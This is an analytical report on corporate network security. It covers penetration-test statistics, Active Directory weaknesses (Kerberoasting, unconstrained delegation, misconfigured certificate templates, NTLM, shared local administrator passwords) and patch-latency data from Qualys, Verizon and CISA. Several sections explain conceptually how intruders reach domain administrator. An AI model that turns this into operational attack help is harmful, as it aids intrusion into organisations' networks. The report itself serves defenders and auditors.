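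The 58% is a share of findings, so misconfigurations could dominate the total even if most clients had none. This would happen if testers found one missing patch at every organisation and twenty bad settings at each of a few. The figure also doesn't measure how many tests reached domain administrator. TechTarget reports that the findings on gaining privileges were dominated by attacks on Active Directory and NTLM relay, in which an attacker forwards somebody else's sign-in attempt to another machine. This shows what testers try once they are inside, and it agrees with CISA's finding that software flaws play a small part.

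Lepide, which sells software for auditing Active Directory, reports that 70 to 80% of organisations have critical weaknesses in Active Directory. The figure appears in its account of the work of Spencer Alessi, a penetration tester who has carried out more than 130 internal tests in four years. The range looks like an estimate from Alessi's experience. Lepide applies it to organisations in general, not only his clients, but companies that hire a tester may differ from those that don't.

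The share of Alessi's tests that reached domain administrator could be lower than 70%, because a tester who finds a critical weakness might run out of time to exploit it or lose access when defenders notice. It could also be higher, if he sometimes reached that level through a weakness outside the directory, such as a password in a file.

According to Lepide's account, Alessi logged more than 1,000 hours of testing in one year. If that year was typical and he spread the hours over about 33 tests, each test took about 30 hours, or roughly four working days. An intruder who stayed in a network for months would have much more time to find the same weaknesses.

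It also estimates how often defenders notice attacks. Most organisations can detect noisy attacks, such as trying one password against many accounts, because security products look for them without any tuning. About half detect the abuse of Active Directory weaknesses, and few notice the exploration that comes before it. These are one person's impressions, but they suggest that a range without active defenders may reasonably resemble many real companies while an attacker is exploring the network.

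Published times to domain administrator seem to come mostly from accounts of single clients. Google Cloud, which sells red-team exercises, described one in which its testers took less than two days to go from the first compromise to full control of the client's internal domain. They used a server without security software as a base and got administrator rights on another system. Without the results from Google's other clients, including those where the testers failed, readers can't tell whether two days is fast, slow or average.

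Lepide describes a tester who cracked the password of a university's built-in administrator account in three seconds. That time covers only the guessing, not the work of finding the account and obtaining something to guess against, so it can't be compared with Google's two days.

### What one test can prove

A failed external test can miss weaknesses inside the network. CISA (2023) reported that its team spent a week testing a large healthcare organisation's systems from the internet and found nothing that would easily let an attacker in. Its phishing emails also failed. When the team started inside the network, however, it took over the domain by several attack paths, using misconfigurations and weak passwords.

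An external test alone would have given the organisation an accurate, clean report, but the domain was safe only as long as no attacker gained a foothold in the network. If one employee had fallen for a more convincing phishing email, a criminal could have had the same access that CISA's team started with.

A failed internal test is stronger evidence that a network is safe than a failed external test, but five days without success still doesn't prove it. Suppose that 80 of every 100 networks have an attack path from an ordinary account to domain administrator, and that a good tester finds it within five days 70% of the time. Testers would miss the path in 24 of those 80 networks and would also fail in the 20 without one. An attacker could therefore take over 24 of the 44 networks where the test failed, or about 55%.

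If a second tester with the same chance of success tried those 44 networks, about 26% of the networks where both testers failed would still have a path. In practice the share would probably be higher, because a path that one good tester missed is likely to be hard for another to find. These percentages are invented, but the conclusion holds whenever most networks have a path and testers miss a fair number of them.

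A tester who succeeds quickly may not learn how many other paths to domain administrator exist. At the hypothetical firm with 1,000 hosts, a tester might guess the service account's password within an hour, both before and after the firewall change. Changing that password would have closed the only path before the firewall change, but would have left five others open after it.

Clients could learn more by asking testers to continue after the first success, as CISA's team seems to have done at the healthcare organisation. This takes more time, and a client paying by the day may prefer to fix the first problem and stop. *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?*, an opinion piece in FedScoop, argues that organisations should agree beforehand on what counts as a successful test, and that reports should state which systems the testers examined, when, and what they left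 out. It also calls for checks that the repairs worked.

At the hypothetical firm, a second test after the password change would show whether other paths to domain administrator remained. A directory audit probably wouldn't, because those paths depend on backup files stored outside the directory.

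## Active Directory misconfigurations and weak service-account passwords

CISA's teams and the commercial testers seldom needed a software flaw once they had a foothold. They mostly used accounts, settings and permissions, and the same few problems let them through at many organisations. These problems recur because most of them come from intended features of Active Directory, so no patch removes them.

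### Guessing a password offline

In an attack called Kerberoasting, an attacker tests password guesses against a service ticket, which is encrypted with a key derived from the service account's password. Any domain user can request a ticket, even for a service they have no right to use, because the domain controller only confirms who the user is and leaves the service to check their rights. The attacker copies the ticket to their own computer, turns each guess into a key and checks whether that key decrypts the ticket.

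Locking accounts after a few wrong passwords doesn't help, because the attacker never sends a guess to the company. The logs show only a request for a ticket, which looks like ordinary work. The account's main protection is the time that guessing takes:

*time to try every password = number of possible passwords ÷ guesses per second*

Suppose an attacker has a computer with several graphics cards that can test 10 billion passwords a second against a ticket that uses the old RC4 cipher, though real rates vary with the hardware. An English keyboard has 95 printable characters, so there are 95⁸, or about 6.6 quadrillion, possible eight-character passwords. Trying them all would take about 7.7 days, and finding a random one would take a little under four days on average.

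There are about 2.8 × 10⁴⁹ possible random 25-character passwords if each character is one of 95. A computer making 10 billion guesses per second would need roughly 9 × 10³¹ years to try them all. An attacker with a thousand such computers could try every eight-character password in eleven minutes but would still have no realistic chance against the longer password.

A stronger cipher helps most with passwords of medium length. To turn each guess into a key, the newer Kerberos ciphers repeat a calculation thousands of times. If that makes guessing a thousand times slower, the eight-character search takes 21 years on one computer instead of 7.7 days.

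These times apply only to random passwords, which people rarely choose. Suppose the Tarn engineer picked "Backup2012!" for the backup account. It satisfies most complexity rules because it has a capital letter, digits and a symbol. Trying every eleven-character password would take about 18,000 years, but attackers try likely patterns first. A word from a list of 20,000, a year from the past century and one of ten common symbols make 20 million combinations, which take two thousandths of a second to test. Even if the attacker tried a million other patterns of that size first, the search would take 33 minutes.

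Trying passwords leaked in earlier breaches is faster still, since testing a billion takes a tenth of a second. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (Hylender, Langlois, Pinto et al., 2026) found that under 1% of directory accounts failed complexity requirements in the median case, while 4% had a leaked password. About 6% reused a password or shared one with another account. The leaked-password figure has a sample of 7,345, probably of organisations or directories, though the report doesn't give the unit. It covers user accounts in general, so the rate for service accounts could be higher or lower.

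An attacker doesn't need to guess every password. If each of *n* accounts has a probability *p* of having a guessable one, then:

*chance that at least one is guessable = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If an attacker has a 2% chance of guessing each service account's password, the attacker has a 98% chance of guessing at least one at the hypothetical firm with 200 service accounts. That account may have few rights, but old service accounts often have many.

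Service accounts also tend to keep the same password for years. A person can choose a new password when the old one expires, but a program can't and stops working. Administrators therefore exempt service accounts from expiry, which gives attackers as long as they need to guess the password. The assumed computer would take about two years to try every random nine-character password, so if the password changed every 30 days, the attacker would have roughly a 4% chance of guessing it before it changed.

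### Permissions and delegation

A directory can contain millions of users, computers and other objects, too many for administrators to grant rights one at a time. *ADSynth* (Nguyen, Falkner and Nguyen, 2024), a paper about software that generates artificial directories, explains that administrators usually put users into groups and objects into containers called organisational units, then give a group rights over a whole unit. Everything in the unit inherits the permission, so every member of the group gains rights over all of it.

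Inheritance saves work, but moving an object can change who controls it. Suppose Tarn's help desk can reset passwords for everything in a unit called Staff, and an engineer tidying the directory moves the backup account there. The help desk can now set a new password for an account that has administrator rights on every server. Nobody granted that right deliberately, and a reviewer checking the help desk's permissions would still see only a sensible rule about staff passwords.

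Other products can attach their own rights to Active Directory groups. In July 2024, Microsoft disclosed a flaw in VMware's ESXi, software that runs many virtual servers on one physical machine. ESXi gave administrator rights to any directory group named "ESX Admins", regardless of who had created it. SpecterOps' *State of Attack Path Management* (2025) reports several real networks in which overlooked permissions gave thousands of users a path to that group. The virtual servers often include domain controllers, so an attacker who controlled ESXi could also take control of the domain. VMware patched version 8 but offered only a workaround for version 7.

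Delegation in Active Directory lets a server act on a user's behalf. For example, when a clerk opens a report on an internal website, the site may have to fetch data from another server with her rights. In the oldest form of delegation, her computer gives the web server a copy of the ticket that proves her identity throughout the domain. An intruder who controls the web server can take that copy from memory and act as her anywhere in the domain. If a domain administrator visits the site, the intruder gets the administrator's ticket too.

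Newer forms of delegation limit which services a server can contact on a user's behalf, but old applications may still depend on unlimited delegation. Administrators can also mark their own accounts so that no server can act for them.

Microsoft's general remedy is to sort accounts and machines into tiers, with domain controllers at the top, business servers in the middle and laptops at the bottom. Administrators don't use top-tier accounts on lower-tier machines, where an intruder could steal the credentials. The Tarn manager who fixed a print queue as a domain administrator broke this rule. SpecterOps writes that organisations spent years and millions of dollars on a strict version of the model, and that only a couple of these environments remain in use. It explains that administrators had no easy way to check whether they had separated the tiers correctly, which is plausible, although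 SpecterOps sells software that looks for such lapses.

### Certificates, old protocols and shared passwords

Many companies run Microsoft's certificate services, which issue digital certificates that people and machines can use to sign in instead of a password. A template controls who can request a certificate, what it can be used for, and who fills in the name on it. If a template lets ordinary users both request a certificate that works for sign-in and choose the name on it, a clerk can obtain one in a domain administrator's name.

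Each of those settings has a legitimate use. For example, an engineer who requests a certificate for a web server has to enter the server's name instead of his own. A misused certificate can still work after the usual response to an intrusion, because changing the administrator's password doesn't cancel it.

Old sign-in protocols stay in use because some machine or program on the network can't use anything newer. Microsoft replaced NTLM with Kerberos as the default in 2000. NTLM lets a computer prove that it knows a password through a calculation on the password's hash, which is why passing the hash works. The still older LM protocol converts letters to capitals and splits a 14-character password into two halves of seven, which an attacker can guess separately. Each half has about 7.4 trillion possibilities, which take twelve minutes to try at the assumed rate.

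Zero Networks, which sells products that restrict movement inside networks, reported in 2026 that 43% of internal authentication traffic still used NTLM. This figure doesn't show how many companies could switch NTLM off, because one old program that signs in every few seconds can produce more of this traffic than a thousand employees.

Every Windows computer has a local administrator account that is separate from the directory. Companies often set up laptops by copying one prepared disk, so each laptop starts with the same local administrator password. An intruder who extracts the password's hash from one laptop can then sign in to all the others. Microsoft provides a tool that prevents this by giving each machine its own random password and storing the passwords in the directory, provided that only the right people can read them there.

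### Routes through a directory

All these flaws can appear on an attack graph, the kind of map used earlier to define an attack path, with accounts and machines as points and permissions as links. SpecterOps contrasts this with an ordinary access review, which lists what each person can use but not what an attacker could take over next. For example, an access review records that a technician is an administrator on a laptop, while an attack graph also records that a manager is signed in to it, so whoever controls the technician's account can steal the manager's credentials.

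One group membership can create thousands of routes to domain administrator. Suppose Tarn has 500 laptops, and an engineer makes the group containing all 600 staff a local administrator on every one so that people can install printers. Four domain administrators are signed in to laptops with those accounts. Each staff account now has four routes to domain administrator, or 2,400 in total, up from none. Including routes that first pass through a colleague's laptop, there are more than a million.

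SpecterOps found networks where all domain users were local administrators on every workstation. This went unnoticed, sometimes for years, because the users never used those rights.

All of Tarn's new routes depend on the same group membership, so they count as a single independent path. SpecterOps illustrates the growth in attack paths with a puzzle in which roads join every pair of cities, so three cities give 6 possible routes and ten give 3,628,800. The real university directory that Nguyen and colleagues examined was much sparser. It had about 100,000 points and 1.2 million links, an average of 12 links per point, compared with 99,999 if every point were linked to every other.

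A route on the map may still be unusable, for example if the manager signs out before the intruder arrives. Like any directory audit, the map also leaves out passwords stored in scripts.

### What directory audits report

Purple Knight, a free auditing program from the security company Semperis, runs more than 185 checks and gives a score out of 100, where higher is better. Semperis' *2025 Purple Knight Report* (2025) gives an average of 61 for users' first scans. Semperis invited nearly 100 keen users to report their own scores in an online survey, and not all of them may have answered. Some may have run the program because they already suspected trouble, and one told Semperis that he had scanned his directory after an attack.

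Scores were lowest for directory infrastructure, a category that includes certificate services. Jake Hildreth, a consultant at Semperis, said that every directory he had reviewed with the program had a finding about certificates. This is consistent with the red teams' interest in certificates, though a finding is not necessarily an exploitable weakness.

The trend is less reliable than the average. Semperis (2022) reported an average of 68 across five categories of Active Directory security, and Semperis (2025) gave the 2023 figure as 72. The fall to 61 could mean that directories got worse, but the 2025 survey also covered cloud sign-in services, and different people may have answered. Large organisations scored below average in 2022 and above average in 2025, a reversal that small samples can produce. Harme (2025) wrote in *Mid-size firms, government trail in hybrid identity security* that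 the 2025 score came from over 45,000 organisations, but that is how many people had downloaded the program.

PingCastle has a much larger sample than Purple Knight and scores in the opposite direction. It adds points for every rule a directory breaks, so a higher score is worse. In a sample report, PingCastle's *Healthcheck analysis* adds 15 points because some accounts have an altered primary group, which can hide their membership of a powerful group. A score of 61 from one tool therefore can't be compared with a 61 from the other.

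Netwrix's *Active Directory Benchmark* (2025), from the company that owns PingCastle, collects results from 44,561 domains with 98.6 million users. It lists common findings by code:

| Finding | Domains | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Some accounts have passwords that never expire | 44,059 | 98.9% |
| No policy requires long passwords for service accounts | 43,785 | 98.3% |
| Every signed-in account has read access intended for pre-2000 software | 38,747 | 87.0% |
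| Some administrator accounts lack protection against delegation | 34,687 | 77.8% |
| Domain controllers don't log everything they should | 33,803 | 75.9% |

Each share is the proportion of domains with at least one instance of the problem. The first row is therefore less striking than it looks, because domains average about 2,200 users and nearly every one will have at least one password that never expires. The fourth row is more informative because it concerns the accounts that an intruder most wants. The counts aren't exact, since the most common finding is listed for 44,589 domains, more than the total. Netwrix calls the page experimental, and the sample contains only domains whose owners ran the program and shared the results.

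Picus Security, which sells software that simulates attacks, ran over 160 million simulations inside organisations' networks, according to The Hacker News (2025). The simulations cracked at least one password hash in 46% of environments, up from 25% a year earlier, according to SC Media UK. The headline of the press release from Picus Security (2025), "46% of Enterprise Passwords Vulnerable to Cracking", is a far stronger claim. For example, if the simulations tested 1,000 hashes in each of 100 environments and cracked one hash in each of 46, they would have cracked 0.046% of the passwords.

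The rise from 25% to 46% could have happened without passwords getting weaker if Picus's simulations collected about twice as many hashes per environment in the second year. If 1% of passwords are guessable, testing 29 hashes gives a 25% chance of cracking at least one, and testing 61 gives a 46% chance. The same simulations reached domain administrator in 19% of cases, DIGIT reported, though not every guessable password gives that level of access.

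Hylender and colleagues combined data from many contributors and also found weak settings. About 90% of the devices they assessed failed a check for a minimum password length of 15 characters, and 97% failed one for locking accounts after wrong guesses. These checks use a strict industry standard, so a company that requires 14 characters fails the first one even if all its staff use 20.

They also sorted 157 known techniques for stealing credentials or gaining privileges by the kind of defence that would help. Restricting permissions would help against about 65% of the techniques, better settings against 33%, password policies against 30% and patches against only 10%. Some techniques have several remedies, so the shares overlap. Criminals may rarely use some of the techniques counted.

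In real attacks, too, only a minority of incidents involved exploiting a software flaw to gain privileges. The report puts the share at 9%, but also says that 83% of incidents involved no such flaw, which would make it 17%. Stealing credentials from Windows' memory was among the most common techniques in real incidents, whereas red teams more often attacked service accounts and certificates. Hylender and colleagues attribute the difference partly to testers starting with access that the client has given them. A penetration test may therefore find a real path to domain administrator that isn't the one a criminal would take.

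### Generated directories and real ones

Researchers who study attack paths rarely have real directories to work with. *ADSynth*, by Nguyen and colleagues, is designed to generate more realistic artificial ones. Older generators, such as DBCreator and ADSimulator, assign permissions largely at random and don't separate accounts into tiers. ADSynth builds departments, groups and tiers as Microsoft recommends, then adds a chosen number of misconfigurations, such as a senior administrator signed in to a laptop.

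*ADSynth* compared its results with one real university directory, where only 0.02% of regular users, or about six of roughly 30,000, had a route to domain administrator. An intruder who took over accounts at random would need more than 3,000 for an even chance of getting one with a route. The secure version of the *ADSynth* directory had a similar share of users with a route.

Most of the university's routes also passed through a few choke points. Some of these carried more than 80% of the shortest routes to domain administrator, while the busiest point in the older generators' directories carried 20 to 40%. A defender would have to remove about 600 links to cut all the shortest routes in an ADSimulator directory, but only 29 in the secure *ADSynth* one, similar to the university's result. SpecterOps, which has a commercial interest, similarly claims that its customers often cut their exposure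 by over 30% within 30 days. That would be hard if real routes were as scattered as those in the older generators' directories.

The match with the university is partly due to tuning, because the researchers could choose how many mistakes to add. When they added many, the choke points disappeared and far more users had routes. Some real organisations resemble that version. Hylender and colleagues report that attack graphs showed about 80% exposure at 16% of organisations, meaning that an intruder with an ordinary account had at least an 80% chance of compromising a key administrator account or system. The report gives no sample size for this figure, but the finding makes one university a poor guide to networks in general.

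*ADSynth* also generates unrealistic numbers of sign-in sessions. Most people at the university used one or two machines, and even among the 30 users with the most sessions, many had fewer than two. In the secure *ADSynth* directory, all of the top 30 had more than 17. Each session is a chance to steal credentials, so a directory with too many sessions gives an intruder routes that a real directory wouldn't.

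SpecterOps' *LudusHound* (2025) says that most practice labs consist of a single domain and a couple of workstations, and rarely include the nested groups, active sessions and excess permissions of a real directory. The tool it describes uses data collected from a company's real directory to build a copy that testers can attack safely. The copy includes mistakes that a lab builder wouldn't think to add, but the company has to let someone collect the data first.

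Few companies will share data from their own directories with outside researchers. *Optimizing Cyber Defense in Dynamic Active Directories through Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used DBCreator to generate directories with 1,000 to 4,000 computers because real data are sensitive and hard to obtain. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) also relied on DBCreator and ADSimulator, although it matched one directory to the size of a real university's and ran some experiments with real session data. Both papers included only three kinds of link: group membership, administrator rights on a computer, and active sessions. Their results therefore don't show how well a defence handles a misconfigured certificate template, a help desk that can reset the backup account's password, or a service account with a weak password such as "Backup2012!".

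## End-of-life systems and the time taken to patch

Patches fix most software flaws, but not guessable passwords or forgotten permissions. Many companies install patches late, and some of their machines can no longer receive them.

### Unpatched and unpatchable machines

A product reaches its end of life when its maker stops supporting it, which includes no longer releasing fixes for new flaws. Some makers then offer extended support, often for a fee, which provides security fixes but few other improvements. For example, Microsoft ended ordinary support for most editions of Windows 10 on 14 October 2025, but companies can pay for up to three more years of security updates. If Tarn has two Windows 10 laptops and pays for only one, only that laptop keeps getting monthly fixes, although both look the same to their users.

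An unpatched machine lacks a fix that its maker has released, and Tarn can repair it as soon as somebody has time to install the update and restart it. An unpatchable machine, such as the test-bench computer, has flaws that its maker will never fix, or that the owner can't fix without breaking something else. Tarn can only replace that computer, disconnect it or limit what may connect to it.

Patch latency measures how long a repair took:

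*patch latency = date of repair − date the clock started*

Studies can measure the time taken to patch from the date the maker releases a fix, the date a scanner first finds the flaw on the network, or the date an authority announces that attackers are using it. Many use the third date and take it from CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list. A flaw qualifies for the list if it has a CVE number, credible evidence of use in real attacks and an effective mitigation, according to SC Media's *You can now nominate vulnerabilities for CISA’s KEV with this form* (2026).

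Patch latency can differ by years depending on the date from which it is counted. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) reported that two of the six flaws CISA added to the list on 26 August 2026 were eleven years old. A company that patched one of them a week later would have a latency of seven days counted from the listing date, even if the flaw had been on its network since 2015.

### Why companies leave them in place

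An update can break the programs that run on a machine, so careful administrators test it first and then wait until they are allowed to restart the machine. This process is quick for laptops, which a company can update automatically in large batches, but slow for equipment that everyone depends on.

*The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026), by Qualys, a company that sells software for finding and repairing vulnerabilities, reports repair times for 52 well-documented flaws on the KEV list. The median is consistently under 14 days for flaws in laptops and other staff computers. It is 116 days for a flaw in Veeam's backup software, 125 for one in Oracle's WebLogic, which runs business applications, and 232 for one in the software on Cisco's network equipment. Qualys chose these flaws because it had complete records of when attackers first used them, so the sample probably leans towards well-known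 flaws, and others may well take longer to repair.

Hospitals and factories may not be free to upgrade the operating systems on their own equipment. A medical scanner or production line often has a built-in computer, and the manufacturer may have approved only one version of the operating system. Installing a newer one could void the warranty or stop the equipment from working. The equipment may also last for twenty years, much longer than its software.

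Other machines have no known owner. Sachin Kode, head of security at ArmourCode, told the trade press that the patch itself rarely causes the delay, and that most of the time is spent working out whether a flaw matters, whose machine it is on and who should do the work. Qualys found that forgotten servers and equipment bought without the IT department's knowledge were among the last to be repaired.

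Public bodies have the same difficulties. Smith (2026), in *AI-Driven Cyber Threats Push Federal Agencies Toward Faster Vulnerability Patching*, lists ageing infrastructure, staff shortages and large amounts of software among the reasons why American agencies would struggle to meet shorter patching deadlines.

### The patch survival curve

Average repair times usually leave out the machines that were never repaired, just as average times to domain administrator usually leave out the attempts that failed. Suppose ten machines at Tarn have the same flaw. The staff repair six of them, after 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 30 days, and never repair the other four. The median repair time for the six is seven days, and it would be the same if the staff had left forty machines unrepaired instead of four.

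A patch survival curve avoids this by keeping every machine in the count. It shows the share of flaws still open after each week:

*share open at day t = instances not yet repaired at day t ÷ all instances*

An instance is one flaw on one machine, so a flaw on ten machines counts as ten instances. Tarn's curve of unpatched instances is at 70% on day 7, 50% on day 28 and 40% on day 91. It then stays at 40% because the forgotten machines are never patched.

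Qualys drew such curves from 1.01 billion records of KEV flaws that it collected from its customers over four years, and it supplied the data for Verizon's annual breach report. Each year runs from November to October, and day 0 is the day CISA listed the flaw.

| Share still open | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 7 | 61.5% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| Day 28 | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
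| Day 91 | 32.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| Day 182 | 25.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| Day 364 | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |

Companies repaired flaws more thoroughly in 2024 than in either earlier year, then fell back to roughly the 2023 level in 2025. The first column is the least reliable because CISA had only started the list in late 2021 and companies were still learning to use it.

Qualys blames the setback on volume. The number of instances rose from 296 million in 2024 to 527 million in 2025, while the median time from detection to repair stayed at nine days. Abbasi (2026), who leads research at Qualys, argues in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that people working by hand have reached a limit and that only automated repair, which Qualys sells, can close the gap. Like Tarn's seven-day median, the nine-day median covers only flaws that companies eventually repaired, so it can't show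 that they kept up their pace on the rest.

Qualys attributes the growth in volume partly to a rising number of flaws and partly to wider coverage of its customers' networks. If customers began to scan old servers they had previously ignored, the share of open flaws would rise even though no network had become weaker.

### How far to trust the tail

Flaws that stay open for months matter more to an attacker than the patching done in the first week, because a flaw that has been open for a year is likely to still be open tomorrow. In 2025 the share of instances still open fell only from 9.7% on day 280 to 9.0% on day 364. Qualys concluded that companies had practically stopped working on the remaining 47 million instances, which it calls a structural feature of their networks.

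The counts are a reason to doubt the end of the 2025 curve. In earlier years, companies kept repairing flaws long after day 364. About 15.1 million of the 2024 instances were open on that day, but only 10.7 million were still open when Qualys stopped counting. For 2025, the two figures are 47.3 million and 47.1 million. Qualys had probably observed many of the 2025 instances for less than a full year, since CISA listed some of the flaws only weeks before the year ended. Instances repaired after Qualys stopped counting still appear as open in these data, which would flatten the end of the curve. Qualys also mentions the short observation time, but expects it to make the tail look slightly better, not worse.

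The same problem affects its figures for average repair time, which fell from 79.5 days in 2022 to 23.6 in 2025. A flaw that CISA listed in September 2025 can't yet have a repair time of 300 days. Some of the improvement will therefore disappear as slower repairs are completed.

There is clearly a tail of unpatched flaws, because all four years have one and there was plenty of time to patch the flaws from the earlier years. Single flaws also show why the tail matters. Qualys tracked Follina, a flaw that let attackers take over a computer through a Word document. The average affected organisation had about 400 vulnerable machines. After 23 days, 42% of them were still vulnerable, and after a year 15 machines were.

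Qualys measures exposure by multiplying the number of vulnerable machines by the days they stay vulnerable. The total for the Follina flaw was about 33,000 machine-days. Of these, 12,000 came from the 30 days when attackers were using the flaw before anyone had announced it, and no patching team could have prevented them. The first 23 days after the announcement added 6,200. The rest of the year added 14,600, although fewer than half of the machines were still vulnerable.

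### Verizon's 26% and 43 days

Verizon used a stricter measure of repair in its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*. Organisations fully repaired 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time for full repair rose from 32 days to 43. The median organisation had 16 such flaws to repair, up from 11, according to CISO Platform, a website for security managers.

The 43-day median almost certainly covers only the KEV flaws that organisations finished repairing. If it covered all KEV flaws, at least 50% would have been repaired, but the share was 26%. SC Media describes the figure as the median time for full remediation per organisation.

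Verizon's median of 43 days may count only the flaws that organisations fully repaired. If so, and if they fully repaired 26 of every 100 KEV flaws, they had finished half of those 26, or only about 13% of all the flaws, after 43 days. The median could even fall in a year when organisations repaired fewer flaws, if they left all the difficult ones unrepaired.

Verizon's 26% also seems to contradict Qualys's figures, which show that companies closed 91.1% of instances in 2025. The figures differ because Verizon appears to count a flaw as "fully" repaired only when an organisation has repaired it on every affected machine, while Qualys counts each machine separately.

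In an invented example, a company has 16 KEV flaws, each on 100 machines, for a total of 1,600 instances. If it repairs four of the flaws on every machine and the other twelve on 88 machines each, it has closed 1,456 instances (91%) but fully repaired only four flaws (25%). Both results can therefore describe the same company in the same year.

The gap grows with the size of the company. If each machine has a probability *r* of being repaired, and the machines are independent of one another, then:

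*chance that a flaw is fully repaired = rⁿ*

where *n* is the number of machines with the flaw. With *r* at 91%, a flaw on one machine has a 91% chance of full repair, a flaw on 14 machines has a 27% chance, and a flaw on 100 machines has almost none. Real repairs aren't independent, because an automatic update usually reaches nearly all of a company's laptops or fails for a shared reason, so large companies do better than this formula predicts. They would still tend to look worse than small ones on Verizon's measure, even with equally good staff.

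Qualys's open share resembles the earlier network measure of weakness density. Verizon's is closer to the earlier measure of prevalence, because one unpatched machine is enough to count against a company. Verizon's figure therefore matters more to an attacker who needs only one vulnerable machine, though neither figure shows whether the attacker could reach that machine.

Tenable, a rival of Qualys that also supplied data to Verizon, gives a gloomier picture than Qualys does in *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). It grouped KEV flaws by product type and found that in nearly all groups, more than half the affected machines remained unfixed. Software development tools were worst, followed by the software that runs virtual machines.

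The share of instances left open can look much higher when averaged across product groups than when calculated across all instances. Suppose a company has 900 instances on laptops, 4% of them open, and 100 on specialised servers, 54% of them open. Overall, 9% of its instances are open, but the average of the two groups is 29%. Tenable may also have stopped observing at a different time from Qualys. Still, its ranking fits the evidence that infrastructure is harder to patch than laptops, and an intruder who controls the software that runs virtual machines may control every server on them.

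### CISA's better news

Patching looks better in CISA's own data. In August 2026, CISA published a review of vulnerabilities in fiscal years 2024 and 2025. According to *CISA warns of persistent software flaws in exploits* (Lagonsin, 2026), the agency found that operators of critical infrastructure were patching KEV flaws faster than in previous years but were still missing its recommended deadlines.

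Lagonsin gives no repair times, and at least one of the article's claims about the review is doubtful. It says that 41.5% of KEV flaws belong to types that experts called "unforgivable" nearly two decades ago. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) and Gale's *What CISA's FY2024-2025 Vulnerability Review Means for Runtime Security* (2026) both say the 41.5% belong to "stubborn" types, which have appeared on MITRE's yearly list of the most dangerous weaknesses almost every year since 2019. "Unforgivable" is a separate label that fits three of today's ten most common types.

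The claim about patching is nevertheless consistent with earlier CISA findings. Cybersecurity Dive reported that critical infrastructure organisations enrolled in CISA's scanning service cut their average repair time from 60 days to 30 in the two years to August 2024. In 2023, according to SecurityWeek, CISA found that the number of KEV flaws left exposed for 45 days or more had fallen by 31% at local governments and critical infrastructure operators, and by 72% at federal agencies.

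An organisation can halve its repair time and still miss CISA's deadlines. CISA used to give federal agencies two to three weeks to repair a flaw in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, so an average of 30 days would be at least nine days late. The operators weren't breaking any rule, however, because the deadlines bound only civilian federal agencies and CISA merely urged everyone else to follow them (CISA, 2025).

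The conflict with Verizon's figures is harder to explain, but the two organisations were measuring different machines. CISA's scanning service checks only internet-facing systems at organisations that chose to enrol, and companies tend to patch those systems fastest. Verizon's measure requires repairs on every affected machine, including those deep inside the network. Suppose Tarn enrols and, over a year, cuts the time it takes to patch its remote-access gateway from 40 days to 20, but leaves a flaw open on one internal server that it would previously have repaired. Tarn's record would improve in CISA's data and get worse in Verizon's.

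Enrolment also nearly doubled during the period, to 7,791 organisations, so part of the improvement might reflect who joined. Newcomers that already patched quickly would lower the average even if no organisation had sped up. The CISA and Qualys figures also cover different periods. CISA's two-year average ended just before Qualys's worst recent year began, and CISA's August 2026 review combined a good year with a bad one, so repairs can be faster than "in previous years" but slower than last year.

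### New deadlines for federal agencies

In June 2026, CISA (2026) replaced its patching rules for federal agencies with a directive that ranks flaws by risk, so future counts of missed deadlines won't be comparable with past ones. Agencies must now consider whether the machine is exposed to the public, whether the flaw is on the KEV list, whether attackers could fully automate an attack, and how much control a successful attack would give them.

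When a flaw meets all four conditions, the agency must fix it within three days and check whether an intruder has already used it, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. *CISA has stopped sending the weekly vulnerability list. Read this one instead* (Heaton, 2026) describes intermediate deadlines of 14 and 60 days. An unexploited flaw on an internal machine can wait until the machine's next planned upgrade.

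CISA tried these rules on the records of one large agency. Only 1% of its vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group, and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. An agency could therefore deliberately leave more than half of its flaws open until that upgrade and still comply. An auditor who counted the open flaws would see neglect, and attackers could still exploit any they could reach.

Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's response to vulnerabilities, doubts that shorter deadlines alone will help. According to Smith, Beardsley said that agencies had done better with slightly more time, because very short deadlines overwhelm IT staff and make it harder to prioritize the worst flaws. The directive addresses this by setting a three-day deadline for very few flaws. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (2026) reports that agencies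 have 180 days, until early December 2026, to meet the new timelines, so the results aren't known yet.

### What the repair figures leave out

All of these figures concern flaws on the KEV list, which omits many of the flaws that attackers use. Gale points out that CISA added 245 flaws in 2025, while VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks, found evidence that attackers had exploited 884. Gale's employer sells a product that competes with patching, but the counts come from CISA and VulnCheck. Companies probably take longer to repair exploited flaws that aren't on the list. CISA found in 2023 that organisations took nine days longer on average to repair unlisted flaws, though these included many that nobody was attacking.

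Repair figures are even less informative about systems past their end of life. Qualys lists "legacy architecture", unclear ownership and restrictions on when staff may change a system among the reasons some flaws stay open so long, but it doesn't estimate how much each contributes. The 9% of instances still open after a year therefore includes flaws that a company could fix immediately as well as flaws on machines it could only retire.

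The end of Microsoft's ordinary support for Windows 10 hardly affects this figure, because Qualys's last year of data ended seventeen days later, on 31 October 2025. Any effect on the curves would appear from 2026 onwards. Counting the Windows 10 computers on a network doesn't show how many are unsupported, because some have paid extended support and some special editions are supported for longer. An auditor would have to check each machine's updates.

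The parliamentary estimate that 28% of British central government systems are legacy counts systems, whatever their flaws, while Qualys's 9% is based on instances of known flaws. A legacy system can have no such instances or hundreds, so comparing the two figures doesn't show that most legacy systems are safely patched.

An unsupported machine can look better than a supported one in a patch report. Many scanners compare a program's version with its vendor's security advisories, and a vendor that has dropped a product may no longer check whether new flaws affect it. If Tarn had installed every update Microsoft released for the test-bench computer, a report on missing patches might list nothing for it but would flag a laptop that was two weeks behind.

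## What internet-wide scans show about exposed systems

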